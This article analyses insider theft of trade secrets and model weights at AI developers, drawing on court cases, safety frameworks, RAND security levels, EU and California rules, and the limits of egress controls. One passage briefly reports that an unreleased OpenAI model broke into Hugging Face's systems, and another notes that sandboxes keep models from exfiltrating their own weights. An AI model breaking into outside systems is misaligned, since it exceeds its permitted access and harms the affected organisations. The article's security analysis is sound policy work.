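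OpenAI's allegation also implies that its own systems let more than 100 files go to personal accounts. It is unclear whether software flagged the transfers at the time or investigators found them later. Apple's letter was a reply to OpenAI, so OpenAI must have known about the transfers by 12 October, 132 days after the employee left, and may have known much sooner. Stanciuc, citing Reuters, reported that the trial is likely to be in October 2027, though OpenAI says it could be ready by June.

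### Phone-chip files and Iran

In February 2026 prosecutors charged three engineers in San Jose with conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other technology companies. The US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* names them as Samaneh Ghandali, her sister Soroor Ghandali and Samaneh's husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi. The indictment also accuses them of theft, attempted theft and obstruction. It has 14 counts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets* (2026), and all three defendants are Iranian nationals.

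The Google secrets in this case concern Tensor, the processor in the company's Pixel phones. Tensor is easily confused with the Tensor Processing Units in Ding's case, but those are AI chips. The documents covered processor security and cryptography, among other technologies, so someone who obtained them might learn how a phone protects its data but not how to build a supercomputer.

Samaneh was a hardware engineer at Google and Soroor was an intern there, and both later joined another technology company. Khosravi applied to Google several times without success and worked elsewhere. According to The Hacker News (2026), prosecutors allege that the three moved files to outside platforms, personal devices and work devices associated with each other's employers, and to Iran. If this is true, Khosravi could reach Google's documents even though Google had not hired him. Access rules limit which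 employees can open a file, but they do little to stop an employee from sharing it with family.

Google said it alerted law enforcement immediately after discovering the incident and has since strengthened its safeguards. Particle.news' *Three Silicon Valley Engineers Indicted Over Alleged Theft of Google Chip Secrets*, a news aggregator's summary, says prosecutors credited the company's own monitoring. If so, Google did better than in Ding's case, where it needed an outside tip. But the summary also says the defendants' access continued during a trip to Iran in December 2023, and none of these accounts gives the dates needed to work out how long detection took.

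The announced charges do not include economic espionage, even though some of the files allegedly went to Iran. Prosecutors therefore don't have to prove that the defendants intended or knew that the Iranian government would benefit. The case against Ding failed on that kind of proof. The February 2026 reports predate any plea or trial.

### Meta's suit against a former vice-president

In February 2024, Meta sued Dipinder Singh Khurana, a former vice-president of infrastructure, in a California state court. He had worked at Meta for 12 years and left for a start-up building AI computing services. Meta alleged that while preparing to leave he uploaded confidential documents to his personal Google Drive and Dropbox accounts, including contracts with suppliers, plans for data centres, and information about employees' pay and performance. It said that at least eight employees named in the documents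 then left for the start-up.

Khurana had a legitimate reason to see most of this, because a vice-president in charge of infrastructure has to know what the company pays for its data centres and which engineers are good. Restricting his access would have made his job hard to do. The alleged transfers went to ordinary cloud accounts, like those in the Google and xAI cases. Meta's complaint is one side's account, and it is unclear how the suit ended.

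A list of talented engineers and their salaries could be worth a lot to a new AI company because it could help the company poach an entire team, with years of knowledge that no court can order them to forget. Model weights would be much less useful to a business that rents out computers.

### Has any insider taken model weights?

Neither these court cases nor those against Ding and Li include a specific accusation that an employee took an AI developer's model weights.

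The best-known leak of model weights by someone with authorised access came from a customer. In late January 2024 an anonymous user posted a language model called Miqu on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. People who tried it noticed that its answers resembled those of a model from the French AI developer Mistral. Within days Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old model. Mistral had trained it from Llama 2, whose weights Meta had already released.

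Mistral had put a watermark in the model, a hidden mark that can help a company identify a copy as its own, but this did not stop the leak. The leaked version was also quantised, meaning someone had shortened the numbers in it to save space. At about five bits per number, a model with 70 billion numbers takes up about 44 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap USB stick. Mensch took the leak lightly, suggesting on the download page that the poster might consider crediting Mistral.

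Something similar had happened to Meta in 2023. It gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and about a week later someone posted a link to them on the forum 4chan. Meta had chosen to share the model widely, so the leak was very different from an engineer stealing a company's most closely guarded system. In both cases the developer lost control of the weights after sending them to other organisations, where its access restrictions and monitoring no longer applied.

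Several things may explain why no similar case involving a developer's own employee has reached court. Fewer people may have access to the weights of an unreleased model than to design documents, and companies have announced special protections for weights. An engineer changing jobs may also have little use for them. A competitor that ran a stolen model would take a serious risk, because the model's answers might reveal its origin, as Miqu's did. An engineer could use a few pages on how to train a better model without leaving such an obvious trace.

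Such thefts may also have happened without becoming known. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice, and a company that does notice may prefer to keep quiet. OpenAI kept quiet after an outsider broke into an internal discussion forum in early 2023 and took details about the company's technology. Executives told staff that April but not the public, because no information about customers or partners had been stolen, according to Arab News' *OpenAI’s internal AI details stolen in 2023 breach, NYT reports*. The public learned of the breach only when The New York Times reported it in 2024. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, and the company believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

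Outsiders could expect to hear of a theft of model weights only if the developer went to court, as xAI did over its code, or reported it to the authorities, as Google did with Ding. The lack of a public case is therefore decent evidence that nobody has been openly sued or charged over stolen weights, but much weaker evidence that nobody has taken them.

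## What do AI developers say about insider theft and their defences against it?

No public case has accused an AI developer's own employee of stealing model weights, but weights are the main thing developers promise to protect. They make most of these promises in safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities a company tests its models for and the precautions it will take if it finds them. A company can train a model to refuse to help a terrorist, but anyone who has the weights can train the refusals out. A stolen chip design does not pose that danger, so the frameworks cover designs much less.

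*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares 12 such policies, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. METR calls the part about theft "model weight security".

### RAND's five security levels

Several developers use security terms from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND. It describes what a company would need to do to protect weights from thieves of different abilities. Each of its five security levels (SL1 to SL5) is defined by the strongest kind of attacker that a system could probably stop.

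| Level | Attackers | Rough scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies, in their routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
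| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

SL3 is the first security level whose definition explicitly mentions insiders. Few disgruntled employees have a million dollars to spend, but they already have the access that a criminal group would spend that money to get.

Insiders matter again at the top two levels, because an intelligence agency can bribe, blackmail or plant an employee. A company at SL3 should therefore be able to stop an engineer who acts alone, but perhaps not one backed by a government. RAND's advice included keeping the weights on a few monitored systems, letting fewer people access them, and setting up an insider-threat programme.

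The levels apply only to weights. A company could reach SL3 and still let every engineer download its source code.

### Anthropic's warning about spies

In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, that he was worried about industrial espionage against American AI companies, especially by China (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He was less concerned here with model weights than with algorithmic secrets, meaning methods for training better models or training them more cheaply. "There are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code," he said. He was sure that people were trying to steal them, and said "they may be succeeding".

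Amodei gave no example and did not distinguish hackers from employees. He made the remark while listing what Anthropic wanted from the US government, which included more help against spies. But a short secret could plausibly be very valuable, because a company may run many expensive experiments to find a single setting that works.

### Which insiders does Anthropic's standard cover?

Two months later Anthropic narrowed its own promise about insiders. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter precautions for more dangerous models. ASL-3 is for models that could, for example, let an unskilled person do work towards a biological weapon that would otherwise take a doctorate in virology. Anthropic promised to be highly protected against most attempts to steal these models' weights.

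The essay *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, published on the online forum LessWrong, quotes the policy's list of attackers. It includes criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, Anthropic's own employees, and state programmes that do not use novel or targeted techniques. But Anthropic then excluded two kinds of employee:

- **Sophisticated insiders** are people who have standing access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access.
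- **State-compromised insiders** are people whom a government has recruited or pressured.

The word "sophisticated" is misleading here because it refers to access, not skill. An engineer who knows nothing about hacking is a sophisticated insider if she can request access to the right system. Anthropic still promised robust controls against the rest of its staff, who it said posed only "basic insider risk", but that promise excludes the people best placed to take the weights.

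Anthropic widened this exclusion on 14 May 2025. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to its log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026). After the change, the policy no longer covered an engineer with access to the weights who wanted to sell them to a competitor. Anthropic made the change in a footnote and called it a minor revision.

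Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3. The timing makes it look as if Anthropic changed the standard because it could not meet the old one. It may also have decided that its earlier wording promised something no AI company could deliver. Either way, critics know that the defence would fail against certain people because Anthropic published that weakness, which is better than implying that the defence would work against everyone.

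The LessWrong essay argued that Anthropic was probably falling short of even the narrower standard. Anthropic runs its models in data centres belonging to other companies, whose employees are not Anthropic's insiders, so the exclusion does not obviously apply to them. The policy requires Anthropic to document how its models meet the standard in a partner's environment. Outsiders cannot easily check whether it does, because a company has good reason not to publish the details of its defences.

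### The insider controls Anthropic describes

Anthropic gave its fullest public list of insider controls in October 2024, when it described its plans for ASL-3. It said many were already in place but that the descriptions were not binding. They included:

- clearance levels and separate compartments for sensitive information, including training techniques
- research tools that do not give their users direct access to the weights
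- temporary access to weights, which an employee has to justify and someone else has to approve
- monitoring of who opens weights and other valuable information
- fake weights, placed as bait to expose anyone looking for the real ones
- regular sweeps of its offices for surveillance devices.

Several of these would protect more than weights. The sweeps, for instance, guard against recorders like the one OpenAI found in a conference room two years later.

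Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. Weights are very large files, so the limits give the company more time to notice that someone is copying them.

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Earlier versions had a separate section on the ASL-3 security standard, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) moved its notes on the ASLs to an appendix and put more emphasis on roadmaps, which set safety goals, and risk reports, which estimate the danger from the company's models. Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May, and none of the changes it announced concerned insiders.

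Two announcements in November 2026 made security more pressing. On the 10th, Anthropic said in the amended S-1 filing for its planned stock-market listing that it had met its threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen current models do. A model that speeds up research would be worth more to a competitor than one that doesn't, because the competitor could use it to build the next model.

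On the 30th, Amodei announced in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said the delay was to improve security and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend) and that no incident had prompted it.

Anthropic's six-week delay is stronger evidence of concern about security than another policy statement would be, because a company in a commercial race would not delay that long without a serious reason. But the announcement is not evidence that Anthropic was worried about its staff in particular, since better security can mean protection from hackers, employees or the company's own AI models.

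### OpenAI's "internal adversaries"

In April 2025 OpenAI said in the second version of its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, that its security practices were designed to protect against "external and internal adversaries". For models with dangerous capabilities, it promised to limit access based on each employee's job and need to know, require multi-factor authentication and company-managed devices, and log access so that it could investigate later.

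"Internal adversaries" could mean anyone from a contractor with a grudge to an engineer working for a foreign intelligence service, and the two require very different defences. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new version, criticised OpenAI for not discussing which attackers it planned to withstand and which it did not, and cited Anthropic's policy as a better model.

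SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (8 July 2025) summarised a Financial Times article in which unnamed people close to OpenAI said the company had tightened controls on sensitive information and increased its vetting of staff.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, OpenAI had adopted "information tenting", under which employees could work only on projects they were cleared for. During development of the o1 model, codenamed Strawberry, staff on the project could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* added that staff needed a fingerprint scan to enter some areas, that OpenAI kept its most sensitive technology on computers that never connected to the internet, and that other systems could reach outside networks only with explicit approval.

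These are mostly controls against insiders, and they protect research ideas as well as model weights. But all three articles draw on the same Financial Times report, so they do not confirm one another.

OpenAI reportedly sped up work on these controls after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025, which OpenAI suspected had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. Fingerprint scanners at the office would not prevent that, because anyone with enough accounts can collect ChatGPT's answers. More likely, OpenAI sped up the work because DeepSeek's success made it more worried about theft in general.

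Later in 2025, OpenAI issued a statement about the hacking abilities of its future models, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*. The company listed "insider-risk programs" alongside access controls, monitoring and egress controls, which restrict the data leaving a system, but did not say what the programmes involved.

### OpenAI's promises in 2026

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new laws in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). According to its short entry on insider threats, the company screens employees and contractors, trains them regularly and monitors for unusual activity. It also runs its models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and by default restricts the data that can leave them. In a separate entry, OpenAI promises encryption, detailed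 logs and approval by more than one person for access to unreleased weights.

Part of the insider entry is about AI rather than people. A sandbox around a running model keeps it from sending out its own weights or tampering with other systems, but does little to stop an employee from photographing a screen.

Most of OpenAI's security announcements that summer were also about its models. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), the company said it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the most dangerous level of hacking ability in its framework. It promised stronger protection for weights, tighter limits on network access and more monitoring. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

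Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into Hugging Face's systems. On 18 August OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it said it had encrypted the model's checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, and tightened access to them. It described these steps in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities, risks and safeguards.

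Encryption of this kind also protects against insiders, because an employee who copies an encrypted checkpoint can't use it without the key. But it can't protect conversations. Four weeks after the release, OpenAI staff found the recorder behind the television.

### xAI's claim of August 2025

In its *Risk Management Framework*, published on 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) was unusually confident about preventing theft, saying its security was already good enough to stop "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing its "critical model information".

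xAI says it discovered an alleged theft by one of its engineers, Xuechen Li, nine days before it published the framework. It sued him eight days after publication.

The claim could still be true if "critical model information" means only the weights, because xAI did not specifically accuse Li of copying any weights. If the phrase includes source code, xAI's own allegations contradict the claim, because Li was one person and xAI did not allege that a state was behind him. The narrower meaning would be odd, though, because xAI alleged in court that the stolen material could save a competitor billions of dollars.

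*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a commentary published after the lawsuit, quoted Elon Musk's statement that an engineer had downloaded the company's entire code repository. It argued that this should have been impossible if xAI had the security it claimed, because a motivated non-state actor could pay an insider to do the same.

This is a strong argument, and it applies to Anthropic too. Anthropic said its standard covered corporate espionage teams but not employees who could get access to systems that process weights. A competitor's espionage team could bribe one of those employees. Anthropic could consistently reply that the theft would fall outside the standard because the team had used an excluded insider, but then its promise about espionage teams would cover only teams that don't bribe these employees.

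xAI (2026) replaced the claim in a framework that took effect on 30 June 2026. It now promises to maintain a "Security Goal" that names the attackers its defences are meant to stop, including insiders, sophisticated non-state groups and state-sponsored actors. It describes encrypted weights, access based on each person's role, regular reviews of that access, and real-time monitoring to prevent unauthorised transfers. The company also says it follows a US government security standard and that outside auditors examine its controls.

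The new version covers more attackers but makes a weaker commitment, since it states a goal of stopping insiders without claiming that security is sufficient to stop them. The weaker wording is probably more accurate. Real-time monitoring would improve on what xAI described in the Li case, where its software recorded the upload but nobody noticed for 17 days. xAI has not said whether the monitoring covers source code or only weights.

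### Google and Meta

When prosecutors charged Linwei Ding in March 2024, Google said that it had strict safeguards against the theft of its trade secrets and had quickly referred the case to law enforcement. The referral was quick only if measured from the outside tip, which came 19 months after Ding's first uploads. After the phone-chip charges of February 2026, Google said it had strengthened its safeguards.

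Google DeepMind's promises about weights are more precise. Version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in September 2025, recommends security in line with RAND's SL2 for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it.

RAND places protection against insiders at SL3. These recommendations would therefore call for protection designed to stop an insider for a model that is good at AI research, but not for one that could help someone make a biological weapon. This is probably because the research model could help a thief build other dangerous systems. The recommended levels are minimums, and Google may protect its models better than they require.

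In its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, Meta said it would limit access to a high-risk model to a core research team and protect the model against hacking and exfiltration. For the most dangerous models, it promised to stop development and limit access to a small number of experts, with security as strong as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. The commercial condition leaves Meta much discretion over how much security to provide. Meta has also published the weights of many of its models, so there is no need to steal them.

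### What do the EU and California require?

Since 2025, two sets of rules have addressed insider theft directly. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to have adequate cybersecurity whether or not they signed the code.

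A company that signs the safety and security chapter has to write a security goal that says which attackers it intends to stop, and insiders must be among them. It then has to take several measures against insiders, or find alternatives that achieve the same aims:

- check the backgrounds of employees and contractors who can access unreleased weights, or might reasonably obtain access
- train staff to recognise and report insider threats
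- run models in sandboxes, so that they cannot send out their own weights.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer "by internal or external parties". The law does not prescribe background checks or any other particular control, but it forbids materially false statements about whether the company is following its framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a company today made a claim like xAI's of August 2025 and knew it was untrue, it would be taking a legal risk.

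These rules probably explain much of what OpenAI and xAI wrote about insiders in 2026. "Security Goal" is the code's term, and OpenAI's entry on insiders lists screening, training and sandboxes, as the code does. Both companies may also have learned from the thefts they alleged or feared, but wording so similar to the code's is weak evidence of that. Anyone may copy METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template based mainly on the code and written for a hypothetical company.

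A theft might not become public under either set of rules. A company that signed the code must tell EU regulators within days if its weights are exfiltrated, but the regulators do not have to publish the report. In California, the theft of weights is a reportable safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. Both sets of insider rules also focus on unreleased weights, so a developer could comply and still give most of its staff access to its chip designs.

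### Why an egress limit protects weights better than documents

Anthropic presents egress limits, which cap how much data can leave a protected system in a given time, as an important defence for its model weights. A calculation with assumed numbers shows how these limits work and why they protect other secrets much less.

A model with a trillion weights of one byte each takes up 1 terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. If the company allows 10 gigabytes a day to leave the system, a thief needs 100 days to remove the model, even if nobody else uses the allowance.

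The same limit barely delays someone taking documents. The figures in the table are based on 0.2 megabytes per page and a thief who can use the whole allowance at a steady rate.

| What the thief takes | Size | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| A trillion weights at one byte each | 1,000 GB | 100 days |
| The same weights compressed to half a byte each | 500 GB | 50 days |
| A model the size of Miqu, the one a Mistral customer's employee leaked | 44 GB | A little over 4 days |
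| 14,000 pages, about as many as Ding copied | 2.8 GB | Less than 7 hours |
| 2,425 pages, the part prosecutors said contained trade secrets | 0.5 GB | About 70 minutes |
| A few lines of code | 2 kilobytes | Less than a tenth of a second |

The last row covers the kind of secret Amodei valued at $100 million. An egress limit protects model weights because they are large, but a valuable secret can be small enough to fit under the limit.

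Even for weights, the limit only delays a theft, and the company has to notice before the thief finishes. If it took 17 days to notice, as xAI did with Li's alleged upload, the thief would have 170 gigabytes, or 17 percent of the model, which would be of little use. If it took 587 days, as Google did, the thief could have copied the whole model almost six times.

To make 14,000 pages of documents take 100 days to steal, the company would have to lower the limit to 28 megabytes a day, or about 140 pages. That might be acceptable for a locked-down system that stores only weights, but it would be unworkable for computers that hundreds of engineers use to write and share documents all day.

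Most document thefts would also start on those computers. Ding uploaded files from a work laptop, so his uploads would not have counted towards a limit on the systems that store Google's weights.

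## What can these cases tell us about insider controls?

Developers publish little about how often their insider controls work, so most of the public evidence comes from court cases. The table covers six cases in which an AI developer's staff were accused of taking its information. Only the case against Linwei Ding has gone before a jury, and the other five rows describe allegations. The detection lag is the time between the first unauthorised taking and the company's discovery of it.

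| Case | What was taken | Access held | Control that failed | What led to discovery | Detection lag | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: Linwei Ding | AI chip and data-centre documents | Needed them for his job | Software logged his uploads but raised no alarm | Outside tip, then a search of old logs | 587 days | Convicted of theft, acquitted of espionage; both sides are appealing |
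| xAI: Xuechen Li | Source code | One of a small group who could open it | Software recorded the upload but did not stop it | Routine log review | 17 days | Restraining order in 2025; no judgment or criminal charge reported by June 2026 |
| OpenAI: Abdulrahman Alfozan | Recordings of meetings | Worked in the building but had no authority to enter the room | Physical security of the room | Staff found the recorder | 2 days for the recorder, up to 4 weeks for the recordings | Charged with illegal recording; trial due in January 2027 |
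| Google: three engineers | Phone-chip security documents | Two worked at Google, one was married to an employee | Access limits did not stop employees from sharing files | Google's own monitoring, by one account | Unknown | Charged; no plea or trial reported |
| Meta: Dipinder Singh Khurana | Supplier contracts, data-centre plans, pay data | Vice-president of infrastructure | Nothing blocked uploads to personal accounts | Unknown | Unknown | Outcome of the lawsuit unclear |
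| OpenAI: employee who returned to Apple | More than 100 files on an unreleased device | Worked at OpenAI for six months | Nothing blocked transfers to personal accounts | Unknown | At most 132 days after he left | Apple denies the claims; OpenAI may file a counterclaim |

The most consistent pattern is the transfer of files to services outside the employer's systems. Ding uploaded documents to a personal cloud account, and the companies allege that Li, Khurana and the employee who returned to Apple did much the same. Prosecutors say the phone-chip defendants used outside platforms.

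In the hidden-recorder case, prosecutors say Alfozan also uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files, as Moon reported in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026). One photograph allegedly showed a term sheet for a deal with another company, according to New York Times reporting summarised in Techkoll's *Åklagare* (2026). If the Dropbox files were OpenAI's, all six cases involve ordinary online accounts or platforms outside the company's control.

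However, uploads may appear often in court cases partly because they are easy to prove, since each one leaves a record of the time, the file and the account. An engineer who photographs her screen at home leaves no trace on the company's systems, and investigators may learn of the photographs only if they already have a reason to seize her phone.

In at least two cases, the company's software recorded the transfer but did not stop it. OpenAI's dispute with Apple may be a third, because OpenAI could say how many files were transferred and that some of the transfers happened just after midnight. No public account describes software that interrupted a transfer.

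Stricter access rules would have had limited effect, because most of these people needed the information for their work. Even if Google had let far fewer people open its chip documents, Ding would still have been one of them. Of the two people without authority, Alfozan allegedly got around the rules by walking into a room, and the phone-chip engineer whom Google never hired allegedly did so through a family member.

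Several of the alleged thefts happened close to a departure. Li allegedly copied xAI's code three days before he resigned, the employee who returned to Apple sent files on his last day, and Khurana was preparing to leave Meta. Discovery also came soon after Ding and Li resigned, but this looks more like coincidence, because neither company made the discovery by checking what a departing engineer had copied. The tip about Ding concerned his presentation in Beijing, and xAI said it found Li's upload in a routine review.

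The detection lags are a poor basis for ranking the companies. Only three are known with any precision, and they depend partly on chance. If xAI's routine review had happened a week earlier, its lag would have been 10 days instead of 17, with the same controls.

### Do AI developers do worse than other companies?

CERT, a security programme at Carnegie Mellon University, has collected hundreds of cases of insider crime that reached US courts. *Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders* (Moore, McIntire and colleagues, 2013) reports that in 48 cases of intellectual property theft, more than half of the insiders took at least some of the information within 30 days of leaving. The paper counts any information a company wants to keep secret as intellectual property, so it is reasonable to compare these cases with trade-secret thefts.

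Moore and colleagues wanted to know how many thefts a company could catch by closely checking departing employees' activity. From 93 cases, they kept the 26 that had the right sequence of events and precise dates. For each, they counted the days between the last known theft and the employee's departure.

They then fitted a curve to these 26 numbers. The curve gives each day, counting back from the departure, a 2.05 percent chance of being the day of the last theft if no theft happened later. The chance that the last theft falls within the final 60 days is then 1 − 0.9795⁶⁰, or about 71 percent. A simulation based on the curve gave almost exactly 70 percent for 60 days and slightly more than 30 percent for three weeks.

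The 70 percent is therefore an estimate from a curve rather than a count of thieves. Moore and colleagues acknowledged that the curve fitted the data poorly, but they used it because they had so few cases. They had not yet tested the 60-day check inside a company.

Such a check might have worked well at xAI, where it could have found Li's alleged upload after 3 days instead of 17.

A 60-day search would have helped Google much less. Ding resigned on 26 December 2023, so the search would have gone back to 27 October and found the 66 files he uploaded on 2 December, which Google already knew about. He had finished uploading to his main account almost eight months before he resigned. He would still count in CERT's data as a thief the check could catch, because the data include only the date of the last theft. A company that finds one recent upload needs to search further back, and Google did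 not do this until it received the tip.

In other ways the AI cases look like ordinary insider theft. Moore and colleagues found that such theft is typically not very sophisticated, that engineers and programmers are among the most likely thieves, and that companies regularly fail to detect it. Pasting documents into a notes app or sending files by AirDrop would have fit in with CERT's cases.

But this doesn't establish whether AI developers do better or worse than other companies. A fair comparison would require the number of thefts per employee with access and the share of thefts that companies catch in time. CERT's 26 cases can't be used to estimate that share, because Moore and colleagues included only thefts that companies discovered after the employee had left.

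The two sets of cases also differ in how much has been established in court. CERT included only crimes that a US court had adjudicated, and guilty pleas counted. Of the six AI cases, only Ding's clearly meets that requirement. Even his might not have qualified for the group of 26, because he still had network access when Google discovered the theft. AI developers seem to make the same mistakes as other companies, but these data are not enough to tell whether they make them more often.

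### How many thefts never reach court?

A theft reaches court only if the company detects it and then someone sues or prosecutes. The total number of thefts is therefore the number of public cases divided by the share of thefts that companies detect, then by the share of detected thefts that become public.

If companies detected half of all thefts and one in five of those became public, the six public cases would imply 6 ÷ (0.5 × 0.2) = 60 thefts. If they detected 90 percent and half of those became public, the total would be about 13. If they detected 10 percent and one in 20 of those became public, it would be 1,200. These detection and publicity rates are invented, and the six cases alone don't show which are closest to the real ones.

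Google's first inquiry into Ding shows that a company can detect an incident without making it public. Without the tip three weeks later, the public would probably never have heard of this one. A company may also stay silent because a lawsuit is expensive and embarrassing, or because it does not want to discuss its secrets in court.

The public cases probably make insiders who steal trade secrets look more careless than they are, because careless ones are easier to catch. Ding promoted his start-up at an event whose organisers published his name. Alfozan allegedly left a second recorder in a bag with his wallet. Someone who memorised a few important settings and told only a new employer would be much harder to catch.

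Detection lags have a similar problem, because a company can measure them only for the thefts it found. A company that finds five thefts within a week and never finds another five has an average lag of less than a week. Public cases are also biased toward long lags. If a company catches an employee within an hour and quietly fires him, there may be no court case, while a failure that lasted 19 months makes headlines. It is unclear which bias is larger.

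**Prevented thefts** are missing too. If employees made 100 attempts to upload secret files, the company's software blocked 95 of them, and two of the other five led to lawsuits, outsiders would see two failures and no successes. These figures are also invented, but a real company could be in this position.

Court papers occasionally mention failed attempts. Google's access rules blocked Ding from some documents after he resigned, and xAI alleged that a former employee had tried and failed to open a document about its data centres. Both attempts became public because each company had found something else worth taking to court.

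One theft proves that a control can fail, but not how often it does. Estimating the failure rate would require a company to publish figures on the transfers it blocked, or to let an outsider test its systems by trying to remove files.

### Are the cases out of date?

Ding made his uploads in 2022 and 2023, so his case may not reflect Google's controls in 2026. The company said in February 2026 that it had strengthened its safeguards. AI models can also read far more log entries than a team of investigators, so the volume of data that Google's witnesses blamed may be less of an obstacle now. OpenAI has used its own models to help trace the hidden recorder to an employee.

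The more recent cases are less encouraging. Li allegedly uploaded files in July 2025, more than a year after the first charges against Ding described how an engineer could copy a company's files to a personal account. OpenAI says its own files went to an employee's personal accounts as late as June 2026. Five days earlier, it had published a framework in which it said it monitored for unusual activity.

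OpenAI has not said when it discovered the transfers, so that monitoring may have flagged them as intended. But if the allegation is true, the monitoring did not stop the files from leaving. Google may well have fixed the weaknesses that Ding exploited, but similar ones seem to have persisted elsewhere in the industry.

### Why is the legal minimum a poor guide to security?

Almost everything the public knows about these controls comes from people trying to win a case. The owner and the prosecutors have to argue that the owner's security measures were reasonable, while the defendant benefits from arguing that they were weak.

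Ding's lawyer Lora Krsulich told jurors that prosecutors and Google were trying to turn the company's employee rules into criminal laws, Bloomberg Government reported. Neither side had much reason to argue that Google's controls met the legal standard but offered poor protection against a spy.

Even genuine evidence about a company's controls can be weak. xAI attached employment agreements, correspondence and the restraining order against Li to its amended complaint against OpenAI. According to Beck Reed Riden, these exhibits were meant to support xAI's claim that it had adequately protected its secrets. But none of them is a test of whether an engineer could upload xAI's code, and the court issued the restraining order because xAI alleged that an engineer had done so.

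Testimony deserves more weight when it is awkward for the witness's own side. For example, a member of Google's security team testified that the main uploads had raised no alarm, although Google needed to look careful. But the testimony was also useful to prosecutors, who could blame the lack of an alarm on Ding's method of copying.

The legal test is also pass-or-fail, so we can infer little about how strong a company's controls are from the fact that it passed. A company with confidentiality agreements and password-protected files might pass, and so would one that kept every document in a guarded vault. Google passed, at least for some of its documents, even though its controls had left it unaware of Ding's copying for 19 months.

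RAND's security levels instead depend on which attackers a system could probably stop. The strongest are states, which can recruit an employee.

Most of the measures that count in a company's favor in court would do little against an insider working for a foreign government. A confidentiality agreement deters an engineer who expects to stay in the country and could lose her savings in a lawsuit, but a government can promise her money and a new life abroad. It can also tell her which documents to take and how to avoid the company's monitoring software. If it asks her to stay in her job for years, a check on departing staff would come too late.

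Governments recruit people inside technology companies. In the Justice Department's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged*, prosecutors accused Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah of passing private information about Twitter users to Saudi Arabia. The users included critics of the Saudi government. Prosecutors also accused Abouammo of giving the FBI false documents about payments from a Saudi official, according to the department's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*. A jury convicted him in August 2022.

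No court has found that a government directed any of the insiders in the table. The judge acquitted Ding of economic espionage, and prosecutors have not charged the phone-chip engineers with it. Prosecutors allege that Alfozan's wife and infant son flew to Saudi Arabia in October on business-class tickets bought by a Saudi military official, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. The alleged purchase is a reason to investigate further, but it is not evidence that the official asked Alfozan to record anything.

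The cases therefore provide no direct test of how an AI developer's controls perform against a state-backed insider. But a company that fails to notice an engineer who pastes documents into his notes and asks a colleague to swipe his badge would probably also fail against someone with an intelligence agency's help. Even a company that had caught Ding immediately might still miss a trained spy.

### Do lapses show that leaders doubt their own warnings?

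Some AI executives warn that spies want their secrets, or that a stolen model could be dangerous. A sceptic might say these warnings must be insincere, because people who believed them would not let an engineer upload files to a personal account.

This argument depends on how much more common lapses are at companies that don't take the threat seriously. Suppose 100 companies take it seriously and 100 don't, and lapses occur at 70 of the first group and 90 of the second. These numbers are invented, but they fit the idea that insider theft is hard to prevent even for a company that tries.

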